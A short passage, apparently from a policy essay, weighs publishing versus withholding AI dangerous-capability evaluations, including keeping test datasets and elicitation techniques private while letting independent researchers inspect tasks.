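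Any of these kinds of secrecy would therefore leave the laboratories about as well informed as they are now, while the public, smaller states and critics would know less. Under a narrower rule, publishers would release the measurements but withhold material that helps people build or misuse models. Shevlane and colleagues' examples of such material include evaluation datasets, which others could use for training, and techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Keeping test questions private also makes it harder for developers to train on them. This would again disadvantage critics, who cannot judge whether tasks are realistic without seeing them, so publishers would need to let some independent researchers inspect the tasks.
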